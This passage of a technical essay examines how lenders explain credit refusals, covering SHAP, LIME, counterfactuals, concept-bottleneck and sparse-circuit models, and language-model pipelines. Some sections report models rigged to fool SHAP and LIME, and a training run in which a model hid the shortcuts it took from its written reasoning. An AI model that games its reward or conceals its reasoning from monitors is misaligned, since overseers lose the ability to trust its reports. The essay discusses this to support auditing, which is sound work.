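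Finally, applicants can exploit rules they can read. Liu and colleagues say an advantage of short scorecards is that people can often work out what would change the result without a calculator. The card company's applicant needs 35 points and can get them by lowering their card balances. If they use savings to do this, they may well become a safer borrower. If they borrow the money from a relative and run the balances up again the week after approval, their score rises just as much but their risk does not fall.

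The company could detect this kind of gaming because applicants would start to cluster just inside the edge of the better band, and people in that band would default more often than their points imply. It could respond by scoring average utilisation over the past year instead of the latest figure. That would make a one-week loan from a relative nearly useless, but an honest applicant who pays off their cards today would also have to wait months for the score to reflect it.

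## Explaining an opaque model afterwards and checking the explanation

A lender that keeps its thousand-tree model can't read the reasons for a refusal directly from the model, but it can query the model as often as it likes. The main post-hoc methods alter an applicant's data, record how the output changes and derive reasons from the results. They alter the data differently, so they can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

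### LIME and SHAP

LIME fits a small linear model around one applicant. The software creates invented applicants by changing the real one's data, 5,000 of them by default, as Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues note in *Rule of Thumb* (2026). It gets the opaque model's score for each and fits a regression in which the invented applicants who most resemble the real one count most. The coefficients are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model *h* that minimises

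Σ π(z) × [f(z) − h(z)]² + Ω(h)

Here *f* is the opaque model, π(z) is the weight of invented applicant *z*, and Ω(h) is a penalty for complexity. Babic and Cohen point out that mathematics doesn't determine how to measure closeness or complexity, so whoever sets up the tool has to decide.

SHAP borrows a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It starts from the average score of a reference group, reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time and notes how the expected score changes. The order can matter, so SHAP averages over every possible order. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the value for input *j* as

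φⱼ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *j*. There are *n* inputs, and v(S) is the average score when only the inputs in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *j*. With 30 inputs there are more than 500 million such sets, so the software usually approximates the sum.

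In an additive model, each input changes the score by the same amount whatever else is known, so the order in which inputs become known makes no difference. An input's SHAP value is therefore the applicant's points for that input minus the reference group's average. For the card company's scorecard, with all applicants as the reference group, SHAP would give shortfalls of 35 points for utilisation and 40 for missed payments, the same as the company can find by subtraction. This holds if the software fills in unknown inputs independently of the known ones. If it estimates missed payments from high utilisation, it shifts some of the points from one input to the other.

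### Two inputs that matter only together

Suppose an opaque model deducts 40 points from applicants who have both high credit utilisation and missed payments, but none from applicants who have only one of these problems. It also deducts 30 points for a short credit history. The lender compares an applicant who has all three problems with one who has none.

| Method | Utilisation | Missed payments | Short history |
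|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Remove one problem from the applicant's record | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Add one problem to a clean record | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Adding either of the first two problems to a clean record doesn't change the score, but adding the other as well lowers it by 40 points. The Shapley calculation averages over the orders in which the problems can be added, so it assigns 20 points to each. Removing either one from the applicant's record restores all 40. Each row is arithmetically correct, but short history is the first reason under Shapley values and the last if the lender removes one problem at a time.

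LIME's result depends on its settings. Suppose its invented applicants cover every combination of the three problems equally. If they all have the same weight, LIME assigns 20 points each to utilisation and missed payments, as Shapley does. If each altered input cuts an invented applicant's weight to a quarter, both scores rise to 32, and short history drops from first place to last.

Conversely, very different models can have the same SHAP values. One example, which leaves credit history aside, compares three rules for an applicant with high utilisation and missed payments.

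| What the model deducts | SHAP values | Points regained by fixing utilisation alone |
|---|---|---|
| 40 if both are bad | 20 and 20 | 40 |
| 20 for each | 20 and 20 | 20 |
| 40 if either is bad | 20 and 20 | 0 |

If the applicant is 30 points short, fixing utilisation leads to approval under the first rule and another refusal under the other two. More computing power wouldn't help, because the SHAP values are already exact.

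Such combinations are plausible in lending. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) gives the example of late mortgage payments that signal much more risk when the borrower owes $200,000 than when they owe $50,000. But naming the combination in a letter could backfire if the borrower responded by paying down the mortgage and fell behind on other loans.

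### Searching for a change that reverses the decision

Counterfactual search looks for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would lead to approval. The lender first rules out inputs that can't change and limits the others to plausible amounts. The software then tries different changes, runs the model on each and keeps the smallest one that leads to approval. To rank the changes by size, somebody must first choose how much, say, €1,000 of debt counts relative to another year with the same bank.

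Firms that sell these tools use different methods to find changes that would get a refused applicant approved. One firm takes the four changeable inputs whose SHAP values count most against the applicant and improves them in equal steps until the applicant is approved. It reports failure if that would take a bigger change than people in the data made within a year. Another firm looks for a group of approved applicants whose position the refused applicant could most easily reach.

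### How lenders' tools performed

The most detailed evidence on these tools is now several years old. It comes from *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by FinRegLab, a US research organisation, and Stanford University. The study tested the tools on 3,000 people whom a model had refused a credit card because it put their risk of default above 10%. The data came from a US credit bureau and covered 2009 to 2017. Five companies used their own tools to name four reasons for each refusal, and the researchers did the same with four open-source tools. The models ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs.

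Nobody knew the model's true reasons for refusing a person, so the researchers used two indirect tests. They first looked for another real applicant who closely matched the refused person on the four named inputs. If those inputs explained the refusal, the model should have refused the other applicant too. They then changed the refused person's four inputs, generally for the better, and checked whether the model would accept the person.

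| How the tool chose four inputs | Complex models: matching applicants accepted | Complex models: refusals reversed | Logistic regression: matching applicants accepted | Logistic regression: refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, most harmful inputs | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

With a good tool, a small share of matching applicants are accepted and a large share of refusals are reversed. On complex models, LIME did little better than chance. The predicted risk even rose by about one percentage point on average after the researchers changed the inputs LIME had named. LIME did much better on logistic regression, where its linear approximation fits well.

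One setting made a large difference to SHAP's results. With some tools that ranked inputs by the size of their effect, whether it helped or hurt the applicant, up to 24% of the matching applicants were accepted. Such a tool can list one of the applicant's strengths as a reason for the refusal.

The matching test can miss errors because inputs are often correlated. Suppose the model refused someone over a recent job change, but the letter named debt. Most other people with the same debt would also have changed jobs recently, so the model would refuse them too and the letter would pass the test. Changing only the debt figure would expose the error. The researchers also changed the inputs most closely correlated with the named ones. The inputs that SHAP ranked as most harmful always had a larger effect than their correlates, but those that LIME ranked as most harmful did so in only 56% of comparisons.

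The tools often disagreed. On complex models, two tools shared an average of 0.74 of their four reasons, compared with 1.76 on logistic regression. Sorting the inputs into 14 categories, such as utilisation or severe delinquency, raised the overlap on complex models to 1.50. FinRegLab recommends such grouping because one input among hundreds has little effect by itself. Grouping can also hide disagreement, though. With only four categories, based on the type of loan, the overlap rose to about 3.5, but a reason such as "credit card" would tell an applicant very little.

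The companies also had to propose changes that would get each person accepted within a year. For logistic regression, they proposed an average of eight changes per applicant, which would have reversed 80% of refusals. The average was 62 changes for XGBoost, which would have reversed 36% of refusals, and 137 for the large neural network, which would have reversed 27%. One tool reversed 98% of the XGBoost refusals, but only by proposing 235 changes per applicant. Many of the proposed changes were larger than any in the data. For about a third of applicants, the proposed changes involved none of the four reasons that the same company had given for the refusal. A lender therefore can't assume that accurate reasons for a refusal will also show the applicant how to get accepted.

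Many of these applicants were far from the threshold, which made the task harder. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide some input names, so they could not test the wording of actual letters. Blattner and colleagues conclude that some tools reliably find inputs related to a refusal, but they can't confirm that these were the most important. They did not compare the tools with models built to be interpretable.

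### Disagreement and manipulation in 2026

Explanation methods still disagree in newer work. Rawal and colleagues trained a model to predict diabetes and explained its prediction for a 30-year-old in two ways. The person's age raised the predicted risk according to SHAP but lowered it according to Rule of Thumb, the researchers' own method. SHAP measures how the output changes when an input changes, while Rule of Thumb measures how much knowing the input helps someone guess the output.

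Rule of Thumb fits one additive model to the opaque model's past inputs and outputs, randomly hiding some inputs during training. It needs no new queries, which suits an outside auditor. But its explanation can include a factor that the opaque model never received, because that factor helps to predict the output. A US refusal letter is not allowed to cite such a factor.

In another test, the researchers altered the data so that age had no statistical link to diabetes. SHAP and LIME still assigned age some importance, which the researchers consider a weakness in tools for scientific discovery. But a lender has to explain its own model's score. If that score changes with age, an accurate explanation has to reflect that, even if age has nothing to do with repayment.

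Auditors who can't query a model often build an imitation of it and apply SHAP to the imitation. Rawal and colleagues did this for Amazon's product rankings. Their imitations were about equally accurate, at 69% to 72%, but the SHAP results differed on which inputs mattered. A lender that explained a purchased credit score this way would have the same problem, because the reasons it gave might describe only its imitation.

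A dishonest firm can also build a model that hides its discrimination from LIME and SHAP. These tools generate many unrealistic applicants, such as someone with no credit cards who uses 90% of their card limit. A model can detect these cases and treat them fairly while discriminating against real applicants. Popoola and Sheppard trace demonstrations of this trick to 2020. Rawal and colleagues repeated it with models that secretly relied on gender in lending or race in predicting reoffending. In nine of ten experiments, LIME and SHAP ranked the hidden input first in no more than 5% of cases. In the tenth, they ranked a harmless decoy first more often than the hidden input. Rule of Thumb found the hidden input in at least 89% of cases.

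The trick depends on invented data, so it is harder to carry out against a test that uses only real applicants. A second rule can't be hidden in a points table, where all the scoring is visible.

Popoola and Sheppard argue that no post-hoc method can certify that a model judges different groups by the same criteria. They cite a 2020 result by Anders and colleagues, which they describe as a proof that axiom-based post-hoc methods such as SHAP can't reliably distinguish fair models from unfair ones. Their own argument is that different causal explanations can fit the same observed data. This gives supervisors good reason not to accept a SHAP chart as proof of fairness. But using a readable model doesn't rule out stand-ins for protected traits either, and a refusal letter has a narrower purpose than certifying fairness.

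*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) argues that post-hoc explanations are inherently unstable because tiny changes in the data can change the explanation without changing the prediction, but it doesn't test this. The large differences between tools in the FinRegLab study suggest that a lender can at least reduce the problem by choosing its tool carefully. Leonelli also objects that anyone who disputes a SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation of the model. That is true of LIME, but exact SHAP values come from the model's own outputs. Their weakness is that they reduce many outputs to one number per input.

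### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

In April 2026, *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* ranked ten post-hoc methods by how well they might support the Act's duties to explain. The researchers rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether its explanations include only inputs that matter and whether similar people get similar explanations. ChatGPT produced the first ratings, and the researchers changed every one after reviewing the literature.

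A lawyer on the team judged which properties each article requires. For Article 86, the right to an explanation, these were faithfulness, robustness and brevity. Within robustness, resistance to manipulation counted half as much as stability. SHAP scored 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity, an average of 0.80. Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, came next with 0.68, followed by RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP values to build rules, with 0.67. The same formula gives 0.67 for the counterfactual tool DiCE and 0.40 for LIME.

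The paper recommends using methods such as SHAP as the main technical evidence and adding counterfactuals or short rules where people need a simpler explanation. It doesn't treat a high score as proof of compliance.

SHAP's rating of 4 out of 5 for resistance to manipulation seems too high given Rawal and colleagues' results. Cutting it to 1 would lower the overall score only to 0.73, and SHAP would still come first. The full marks for faithfulness apply to exact SHAP values, and some approximations would score lower. Full marks also don't mean that an applicant can act on the explanation, as the three rules with values of 20 and 20 show. The researchers found that different legal weights did not change the ranking, but they kept the ratings fixed in that test. The paper excludes models that are interpretable by design, so a lender can use it to choose among post-hoc tools but not to decide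 between an opaque model and an interpretable one.

### Whether these are the actual reasons

Babic and Cohen object to post-hoc explanations even when they are plausible. They imagine a law school that admits students with a neural network, using only college grades and an admission test. The school explains each decision with a straight line that approximates the network near that applicant's grades and test score. The school might then tell an applicant with a very high test score that a grade average of 3.0 is enough, when the network requires 3.4. Two rejected applicants could also receive different lines, and each would have been admitted under the other's line. If they compared their explanations, they would realise that the school had not told both of them the rule it used.

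In another of their examples, a prisoner asks a judge's clerk why the judge refused parole. The clerk looks through that morning's cases, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school diploma in prison, and gives the missing diploma as the reason. The pattern is real, but the judge may not have cared about diplomas. If everyone granted parole had worn a blue T-shirt, the clerk could have found that pattern as easily.

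The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield replies that a decision needs legitimate reasons, but that these don't have to be the actual ones. On her view, a bank could cite low income if the applicant's income was low and the law allows banks to consider it. Babic and Cohen answer that people who ask for a reason want to know what led to the decision. US and EU law both support their position on credit decisions.

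A better reply is that a lender can change one input and rescore the applicant in a fraction of a second, while the clerk can't rerun the hearing with a diploma added to the file. If the score doesn't change, the lender knows not to cite that input on its own. An approximation that has passed such tests is evidence about the model itself.

For a US notice, that may be enough, because the lender only has to name the main factors. In a 2022 circular, since withdrawn, the CFPB told lenders to validate the accuracy of any approximations they used, but it didn't say how. The European duty is harder to meet, because naming four inputs correctly does not describe a procedure. Babic and Cohen's point about advice also remains strong, since an explanation that is accurate for inputs close to an applicant's own can mislead the applicant about what would happen after a large change.

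### Checking an explanation before sending it

The first check is to change the inputs named in the letter and see whether the decision changes. The lender can set each input to a value typical of people who narrowly passed, first separately and then in every combination. Four inputs give 16 combinations, so checking 3,000 refusals takes 48,000 queries, which require little computation with a tree ensemble. Related inputs have to change together, because a lower card balance also means lower utilisation. An applicant far below the pass mark may still fail even with all the inputs changed, so the lender should record the increase in score as well as the decision.

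The lender can use the same queries to find inputs whose effects depend on each other. For any two inputs, it subtracts the deductions for each one alone from the deduction for both together. If the deduction for both is 40 points, the result is 40 when the model deducts points only if both are bad, 0 when it deducts 20 for each, and −40 when either one is enough for the full deduction. If the result is far from zero, the letter may need to name the combination.

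For comparison, the lender should also change four randomly chosen inputs and the four most closely correlated with the named ones. If the score moves just as much, the tool has not found the main reasons. The lender can then look up real applicants who match on the named inputs and count how many it approved. The FinRegLab study's figures of 4% for SHAP and 33% for random inputs are rough guides to a good and a bad result, although they depend on the lender's overall approval rate.

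Next, the lender reruns the explanation with different random seeds, another sample of the reference group and trivial changes to the applicant's data, such as €5 more income. It should decide beforehand how much variation to accept. A swap between the fourth and fifth reasons matters little, but if the first reason keeps changing, the lender needs more samples or a different tool.

The lender can check the explanation further with a different kind of method. Agreement between LIME and SHAP proves little, because the same trick can fool both. Comparing SHAP with the results of removing one problem at a time is more useful, since a large difference often points to a combination of problems. The lender should also break down all these results by group where the law allows. Popoola and Sheppard cite evidence that explanations tend to be worse for demographic minorities, which an overall average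 could conceal.

The log for each refusal should contain the model version, the applicant's data as scored, the reference group, the tool's settings and seeds, the result of every check, what the lender did about any failures, and the final wording. If the explanations for one refusal in ten fail a check and the lender sends the letters anyway, the log will show that it had reason to doubt what it was telling people.

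## Explaining decisions made with language models

Suppose the lender drops its application form and has a language model read the car-loan applicant's bank statements, payslips and covering letter. The model outputs "approve" or "refuse". The lender still owes the applicant the same explanation, but the interpretable models it could use for tabular data don't work on a letter.

A points table needs inputs that mean the same thing for every applicant. If the inputs are the words in a letter, a table that assigned points to each word would deduct as much for "missed" in "I have never missed a payment" as in "I missed two payments". An additive model with terms for pairs of words could handle "never missed". But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) has about five billion pairs, and the word that reverses the meaning may be several sentences away.

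A language model takes context into account by passing the text through many layers, where the numbers that represent each token change in response to the tokens around it. Those numbers are hard to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that single neurons activate in patterns that don't match human concepts, possibly because the network packs many concepts into the same neurons. Many firms also rent their language model from a supplier and never see its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, so they can't examine how it works internally without the supplier's help.

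### Deciding only from named concepts

A firm can use a concept bottleneck model, which bases its decision on a short list of concepts that people understand. The model first scores the text on each concept, such as "steady income" or "recent missed payment". It then computes the decision from those scores alone, often as a weighted sum, so the second step works much like a points table.

In *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability Will Likely Result In A Performance Trade-Off*, Kenny and Shah (2024) built an interpretable model to decide from a global insurance company's written accident reports whether the insured driver was liable, not liable or partly liable. A domain expert defined eight concepts, such as "claimant took no defensive action", and two outside firms marked where they occurred in 2,000 reports. The model compares each sentence of a new report with an average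 of the marked sentences for each concept, keeps the best match and multiplies it by a weight. The researchers fixed the sign of every weight in advance, so evidence against the insured driver could only push the result towards liability.

The constrained model classified 60.75% of reports correctly, compared with 68.68% for the original language model. On a public set of beer reviews, accuracy fell from 84.16% to 77.41%. Some versions that learned their own concepts did slightly better than the original model, but those concepts had no names that an insurer could use to defend a decision.

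With such a model, an insurer could show a judge which sentence counted and which concept it matched. But when the researchers tested the model on marked sentences, its top-scoring concept was the right one only 46% of the time, and the two firms that did the marking often disagreed. Some of the concepts, such as "insured vehicle liable", nearly restate the verdict. Kenny and Shah chose broad concepts over specific ones like running a red light so that the model would generalise, but a driver who disputes liability needs to be told the specific reason.

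A concept score can also carry information that its name leaves out, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a model scores "steady income" from 0 to 1 and refuses anyone below 0.80. Two applicants have the same job and the same pay, but the one from a wealthy district scores 0.81 and the other scores 0.79. The refusal letter would give income as the reason, even though the district made the difference. Training can cause leakage because it rewards accurate decisions, and information can affect the decision only through the concept scores. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that leakage can make a model accurate but its explanations unfaithful.

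Researchers commonly agree that training the two steps separately leaves very little leakage. But *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that a model needs some leakage to stay accurate when its list of concepts is incomplete. It also disputes the common claim that leakage necessarily stops people from correcting a concept score and getting a sensible new decision. Even if both points are right, they don't help a lender much, because information that affects a refusal but isn't on the list will be missing from the letter, however much it improves accuracy.

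### A language model with a concept layer

Kenny and Shah's model only sorts text into classes. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a model of eight billion parameters that writes text and has a concept layer built in. Before the model produces a token, this layer splits its internal state into about 33,000 concepts with names, about 100,000 that the model discovered in training, and a remainder. The score of each candidate token is then an exact sum:

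token score = named concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that the two groups of concepts together account for 87.6% of the total size of these contributions. The figure doesn't show how much comes from named concepts. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, all trained with more computing power, had averages ranging from 48.2% to 67.3%. Those six models are far behind the best of late 2026. In smaller trials, the company found that the concept layer had a small, fixed effect on how performance improved with computing power, so the penalty might not grow with model size.

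The sum is of limited use for a refusal letter. In one of the company's examples, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the largest contributions to part of the answer come from two topics, "Risk and Danger" (0.017) and "Investing and Capital Markets" (0.011). If Steerling refused the car loan, a similar list might show a judge that the answer had to do with debt, but not that repayments took up 55% of the applicant's income. Steerling can also rank the words of the application by their influence on the answer. That comes closer to a reason, but it uses a feature-attribution method of the kind firms apply to opaque models.

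The exact sum also covers only the last step. Most of the network comes before the concept layer and computes the concept scores, and nobody can read that part. Guide Labs says it does not claim that people can understand the entire model. It also gives an example of leakage, in which a concept labelled "sports" carries hidden information about gender. An explanation using that label would add up correctly but leave out the gender information, which would matter most to a court.

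In a forum thread about *Steerling-8B*, one reader suspected that training the concept scores to match labels could make the model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The design partly answers this objection because the concept scores feed into every token, but it doesn't guarantee that each score measures the concept in its label.

Lenders can't easily use Steerling yet. Guide Labs provides the weights for research and evaluation. Its *Introducing Clarity* (2026) describes a platform built on Steerling, which is available by invitation only as a research preview. The company also advertises that Steerling can trace an output to its training data. This feature finds training texts that resemble the output, but the resemblance is not evidence that those texts caused it.

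### Transformers with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself easier to read. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to follow.

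For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then deleted parts of the model until only the smallest set that could still do the task was left, which they call a circuit. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One circuit, which has nine connections, closes quoted text with the right quotation mark, single or double. Two neurons detect the opening mark and its type, and a later part of the network copies the type to the end.

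People who understand a circuit in a language model can predict mistakes the model will make. For example, one circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging over all the preceding text. Researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model misjudge the depth, and it did. A financial supervisor would value being able to predict a credit model's mistakes in this way.

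Nobody can offer a circuit-level explanation for a credit model, however. Gao and colleagues picked three circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work to interpret. Their models use 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) adds that large parts of even these small models remain uninterpreted.

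*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, by a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, repeats the work on short English sentences. It confirms that sparse models usually have smaller circuits and that the circuits look readable. But it also finds a more basic problem, which is that the method for extracting circuits works even on a nonsense task. The researcher asked for a circuit that would follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's name with "when". About 30 parts of the model were enough to do this more than 95% of the time, although the model had no reason to have learned such a rule.

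In a second test, the model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", matching the gender of the first name. All the examples used to extract the circuit paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The extracted circuit often used this wrong rule. The full model can't have been using it, because it was still right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender. An explanation based on such a circuit would have been clear and accurate on every example used to find it, but wrong about how the model worked. The researcher attributes the error to the extraction method, not the sparse training. The replication also switched off parts of the model differently from OpenAI's procedure, which may have made its circuits less faithful.

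A model's components can do different things on different inputs, so *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* tests whether people can understand individual weights across all the training data rather than on one task.

### Looking inside an ordinary model

A firm with access to an ordinary model's weights can search it for concepts after training. One way is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a name, such as "overdue bills". Circuit tracing then links features into a graph that runs from the words of one prompt to the model's answer.

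These graphs leave out a lot. According to Gao and colleagues, one method built from such features needs thousands of them and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a behaviour. Anthropic's circuit tracing gives cleaner graphs for commercial models, but it covers only one prompt at a time and doesn't fully explain how the model selects which earlier words to draw on. A lender would need an explanation for any applicant who sued, but *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that Anthropic's graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried.

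The features may also depend on chance. Guide Labs cites 2026 research in which autoencoders trained from different random starting points found different features in the same model, and random versions did as well as trained ones on some standard tests. Guide Labs has a rival product, but the problem is serious if the finding holds up, because two experts in a court case could study the same refusal and produce different lists of concepts, each with good evidence for their own list.

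This work is more useful to a lender for finding possible problems to investigate. If its analysts find a feature that responds to mentions of nationality, they can switch it off and rerun a thousand past applications. If many refusals turn into approvals, the lender has found a serious problem and should tell its supervisor. If nothing changes, the lender has learned less, because the model may also represent nationality somewhere else.

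### The reasons a model writes

Language models can also write reasons for their answers, and many write pages of reasoning before they answer. The model produces this text in the same way as any other text. Ordinary training does not ensure that it describes the computation behind the answer, even though it reads like the explanation the applicant wants.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer by adding an influence themselves. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to test questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In many settings, the written reasoning mentioned the hint in fewer than one in five of those cases. The models they tested are now old, but newer ones can have the same problem, and training can make it worse.

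*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on 13 October 2026, describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but it did not necessarily take fewer. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

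If a lender's lawyers notice that a language model's reasoning sometimes mentions an applicant's neighbourhood, they may ask the developers to train this out. The model would then stop mentioning the neighbourhood, but might still use it in its decisions. The lender would lose its best warning sign, and the written reasons could mislead a judge. OpenAI considers written reasoning useful for spotting problems such as deception, but calls full reliance on it "a brittle strategy".

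The lender therefore needs evidence other than the model's written reasons to show what affected the decision. As with any opaque model, the lender can change one fact and run the model again, here by editing the bank statement so that repayments take up 28% of income. It should run each version perhaps 20 times, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If approvals rise from one in 20 to 18 in 20, debt clearly mattered. The lender can show a supervisor these figures, but they don't describe the procedure that led to the refusal, and an edit that nobody thought of might have had as large an effect.

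### True reasons that don't help

A lender may also have another system make the decision and use a language model only to write the letter. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied this arrangement with 20 language models and seven sets of rules, including those for US food assistance, student aid and public housing. The rules fully determined each denial, so every explanation could be checked against the real grounds.

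In one case, a family applied for public housing with assets above the $100,000 limit. It also owned a home suitable to live in, which alone made it ineligible. In the denial letter, the model wrote that the family's assets were too high. This was true, and the model cited the right regulation. But if the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be denied again because of the home.

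The study counted an explanation as useful if changing the facts it cited, but not the person's request, could reverse the denial. The table gives the results for denials chosen because they had more than one ground.

| Models | Share of explanations that were useful |
|---|---|
| Small open models (8 to 21 billion parameters) | 23–70% |
| Larger open models (27 to 32 billion) | 44–97% |
| Leading commercial models | 92–99% |

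The leading models' average fell to 84% when there were four or more independent grounds. The measure is also generous, because an explanation counts even if it doesn't tell the person which change to make. When 13 of the models wrote directly to the applicant, following their advice exactly as written would have reversed between 8% and 56% of denials, depending on the model.

The usual checks missed these failures. Three language models acting as judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations as correct or nearly so, whether or not they were useful. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge distinguished useful explanations from useless ones almost every time. A lender that reviews its letters should ask that question too. Whatever the answer, a US credit notice may not omit a principal reason.

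Asking for every rule behind the denial helped all the open models that had room to improve. Withholding the rules lowered scores sharply. When one of the best open models saw only the application and the result, its score fell from 97% to 58%, and on public housing from 100% to 15%. A lender that asks a language model to explain a refusal without giving it the rules is asking it to guess. The study concludes that explanations should come from the decision rules themselves, which requires a system whose rules someone can list.

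### Letting a readable model decide

A lender can build such a system by having the language model read the documents and fill in a form with a fixed set of facts, quoting the passage it used for each one. A person checks the form, and the points table determines the decision. The figures below are invented, but the points come from the original car-loan table, where an applicant needs 50.

| Fact | From the language model | Points | After the applicant's correction | Points |
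|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments in the past two years | one | 15 | one | 15 |
| Debt repayments as a share of income | €1,320 of €2,400, or 55% | 0 | €680 of €2,400, or 28% | 25 |
| Time with current bank | four years | 10 | four years | 10 |
| Total | | 25 | | 50 |

The language model counted a monthly transfer of €640 to "M. Huber", the applicant's landlord, as a loan repayment. The applicant saw the line quoted on the form, sent in the lease and got the loan. If the language model had made the whole decision, its explanation might have mentioned only "high financial commitments", which the applicant would have found much harder to dispute.

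The lender still can't explain how the language model came to treat the rent as debt, but it doesn't need to as long as people can compare the entry with the bank statement. The lender can give a judge the documents, the completed form, any corrections and the full points table, and state exactly how those facts led to the refusal. It should also generate the refusal letter from the table with fixed phrases, because a language model might leave out a reason.

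*Caption Bottleneck Models* uses a similar division for images. A ready-made model describes a picture in words, and a separate classifier decides from the descriptions. The researchers don't retrain the first model, so it can't learn to encode extra information in its descriptions to help the classifier. The lender should likewise avoid training its document reader on which borrowers later defaulted. Otherwise, "late payments" might come to mean "late payments, or other signs of a bad borrower".

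Some opacity remains even then, because a checker can use the quoted passages to catch wrong entries but not facts that the language model overlooked. If the model missed a second salary paid into another account, the form would still look correct. Someone must read the complete files to find such errors, at least for a random sample and for refusals close to the pass mark.

The form also has to stay short. If the language model gets each fact right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, about 94% of forms with three facts will be entirely correct, compared with about 55% of forms with 30. An employee checking 30 entries on hundreds of forms a day will probably start approving them unread. Sending applicants the completed form before the decision would help catch errors, because they know their own finances and have a reason to look. Few, however, will point out a mistake in their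 favour.

Facts that call for judgement are the hardest to handle. Suppose the lender adds "gives a credible explanation for late payments" to the form. Nobody can check this against a bank statement, and the language model may rate a letter as more credible because it is well written. Leakage would then return through an entry that looks like a fact. The lender can test for this by rewriting the letters in plainer language or under different names and checking whether the answers change. If they do, it should replace the entry with something a person can verify, such as "hospital stay during the month of the missed payment".

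A points table with three inputs also ignores everything else in the documents, which may make it less accurate than a language model that reads them freely. The lender can measure the difference in accuracy on past loans, but it has to use loans made after the language model's training data ends. Otherwise, the model may have read about events that an employee could not have known about at the time. If a supplier updates the language model, the entries on the form can change while the points table stays the same. The lender should keep a few hundred files with answers that people have checked, and run those files through every new version before using it on applicants.

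## Presenting a model to supervisors

A bank supervisor examining the car lender will ask for test results like these, and for much else the applicant never sees. The supervisor wants to know whether the model could be wrong about thousands of loans at once, and whether anyone at the lender would notice. If a model underestimates every approved borrower's risk by a third, the lender can lose money on those loans even though its refusal letters are accurate.

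Banks guard against this with procedures they call model risk management. For fifteen years the main US text on the subject was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It is usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", meaning that objective people who understand a model look for its weaknesses and get them fixed. These people need competence, an incentive to find fault and enough influence to force a change. The agencies warned that staff who use a model are less likely to question a result that benefits them. A sales manager, for example, has little reason to complain that the model approves too many loans.

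A points table helps with competence, because a loan officer can follow it as well as a statistician can. But it doesn't give anyone a reason to object or the power to stop a launch, so the supervisor still has to ask who validated the model, whom they report to and whether they have ever had a model changed.

### What goes in the file

SR 11-7, which US regulators replaced in April 2026, describes the evidence behind a model in more detail than its successor does, so a lender can still use it as a checklist. A file that follows both texts would contain roughly these parts.

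| Part of the file | What the reviewer looks for | What an interpretable model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | Which loans the model is for and where it becomes unreliable | Little |
| Design | The method, the assumptions and the alternatives the lender considered | The reviewer can inspect every row or curve |
| Data | Sources, errors, gaps, and whether past applicants resemble future ones | Little, although an odd curve can expose an error |
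| Testing | Accuracy on later loans and behaviour at extreme values | The reviewer can read off the behaviour at extreme values, but accuracy needs the same tests |
| Responsibility | Who built, validated and approved the model, and who owns it now | Nothing |
| Monitoring | What the lender checks, how often, and what result triggers action | The lender can trace some problems to one row |
| Changes | Versions, manual edits and the reasons for them | Edits are easier to describe |

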